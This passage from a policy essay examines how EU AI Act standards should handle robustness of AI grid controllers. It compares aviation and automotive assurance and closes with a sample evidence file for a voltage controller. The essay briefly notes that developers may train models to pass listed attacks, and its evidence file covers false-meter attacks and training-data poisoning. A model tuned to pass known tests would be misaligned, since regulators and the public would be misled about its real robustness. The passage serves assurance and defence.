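Such standards would take years to write, and the general ones are already late. Developers might also train their models to pass the listed attacks, as some have done with language models. Local grids differ too, so a limit of three false meters might be strict for one grid and trivial for another. It therefore seems better for a standard to specify how to choose the attacker's access than to set the number of meters. For example, it could require tests in which the attacker controls every meter that reports through a manufacturer's cloud platform.

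The July amendment requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers meet the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. Electricity supply and road-traffic management aren't in Annex I, so the requirement won't by itself produce a standard for grid controllers.

### Who writes the standards

If standards supply the details of Article 15, the people who write those standards decide how much protection the public gets. A requirement to test against six false meters instead of two could cost manufacturers a lot of money, and outsiders can't easily see who argued for which number.

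Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. According to her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the group complained that the public cannot access the agendas and minutes of the joint committee on AI or information about its members. The group wants rules similar to those for the Commission's expert groups. Anjinho considered the issue significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished standards, but it didn't decide whether this also applies to documents from the drafting process.

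Defenders of the current system deny that it is secretive. *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting and refers to a mandatory code of conduct for all participants. Outsiders can also comment during public enquiries, although DIN charges at least €149.80 for the English draft of the cybersecurity standard. Confidentiality may help experts speak freely, for instance about weaknesses in their employers' products. That is a reason to keep some contributions anonymous, but hardly one to withhold the list of participants.

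On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations aren't legally binding. Work on prEN 18229-5 has only just begun, so publishing its participant list and minutes could still influence the standard.

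### How aircraft and cars compare

Aviation relies much more on outside review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* notes that the July amendment leaves aviation's own conformity assessment and authorities in place. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs and decides how closely to examine each part of the evidence based on the risk.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes what this evidence might look like for systems that assist or work with people, under an approach it calls learning assurance. A manufacturer first defines the conditions in which the model has to work, such as the altitudes, weather and lighting for a camera that recognises runways. The manufacturer then shows that the data cover those conditions and that the test data are independent of the training data. Next, it documents the training and checks how stable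 the model is and how it behaves in adverse conditions. It has to check the model again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware, because the model may behave differently there. The manufacturer is also expected to analyse security threats specific to AI. The paper is guidance and doesn't set a general pass mark for adversarial robustness.

For cars, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles. It builds on two standards, ISO 26262 for faults in electronics and ISO 21448 for dangers that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI, justifies its choice of data, analyses possible errors and plans how to monitor the cars on the road. The manufacturer then combines the results in an assurance argument, a structured case for why the remaining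 risk is acceptable. The specification leaves deliberate attacks mainly to a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

| | Main evidence | Who examines it before use |
|---|---|---|
| Grid controller under the AI Act | Technical documentation and tests against the provider's own thresholds | The provider |
| AI in an aircraft | Learning-assurance records for data, training and the installed model | The manufacturer, then EASA |
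| AI in a car | Assurance argument under ISO/PAS 8800, if the manufacturer uses it | The manufacturer; an approval authority checks the vehicle against the legal rules |

ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary. A car developed under it still needs type approval from a national authority, which may use the assurance argument as evidence.

A grid operator could adopt the structure of aviation's evidence. In particular, it could define the model's required operating conditions before collecting any data, and test the installed version as well as the one in the laboratory. But it couldn't copy the whole system, because airlines fly thousands of aircraft of the same design, which makes it worthwhile to examine each design for years, whereas a grid controller may fit only one local grid and need retraining every month.

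### An evidence file for a voltage controller

An assurance argument for a grid would include each safety claim, the evidence for it, and a statement of what the evidence doesn't cover. The file below is for an invented controller that sets the solar inverters on one local grid. The voltage must stay below 105% of nominal, and a conventional fallback controller takes over if it reaches 104%.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains unproven |
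|---|---|---|
| The controller fits this grid | Grid model, list of solar installations, software version and date of last training | Whether the grid records are correct |
| It keeps the voltage below 105% in normal operation | Simulation with two years of load and weather data, without a violation | Weather and load patterns that didn't occur in those years |
| It withstands false readings from any three exposed meters | Gradient, random and custom-built attacks in 3,000 random situations, all unsuccessful (95% upper bound of 0.1%) | Stronger attacks, a fourth meter, and rare situations that an attacker could wait for |
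| It never increases solar feed-in when all its readings are above 103% | Formal proof for all readings from 103% to 110% | False readings that hide a high voltage, and errors in the verification program |
| The fallback keeps the voltage below 105% | Stability proof, plus hardware tests in which it took full effect within 5 seconds | Differences between the real grid and the equations, and attackers who reprogram the fallback |
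| The takeover works even if one of its three voltage meters is false | Three separately connected meters; a red team failed to reach two of them in two weeks | Other ways to reach two meters, including help from an insider |
| Nobody has poisoned the training data | Access logs and comparison with a separate archive | Small changes made in both archives |
| The evidence stays valid | Plan to repeat the attacks after every retraining or grid change | Loss of robustness between tests |

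Each claim needs a threshold and the date the company set it. The file should also name the person who ran each test and state whether they work for the company. For the attacks on the meters, the company would attach a full test report, including failed attempts.

The claims aren't equally important. If an attacker finds a better way to mislead the learned controller, the fallback can still prevent harm. But the fallback takes over only when its meters show that the voltage has reached 104%, so an attacker who falsifies two of the three meters could defeat both the controller and the fallback. The evidence for the meters is also among the weakest in the file, because one red team's two weeks of unsuccessful attempts don't establish a failure rate. Adding two separately connected meters would let the takeover tolerate two false readings instead of one, which would probably improve safety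 more than running another 27,000 attacks to lower the upper bound from 0.1% to 0.01%.
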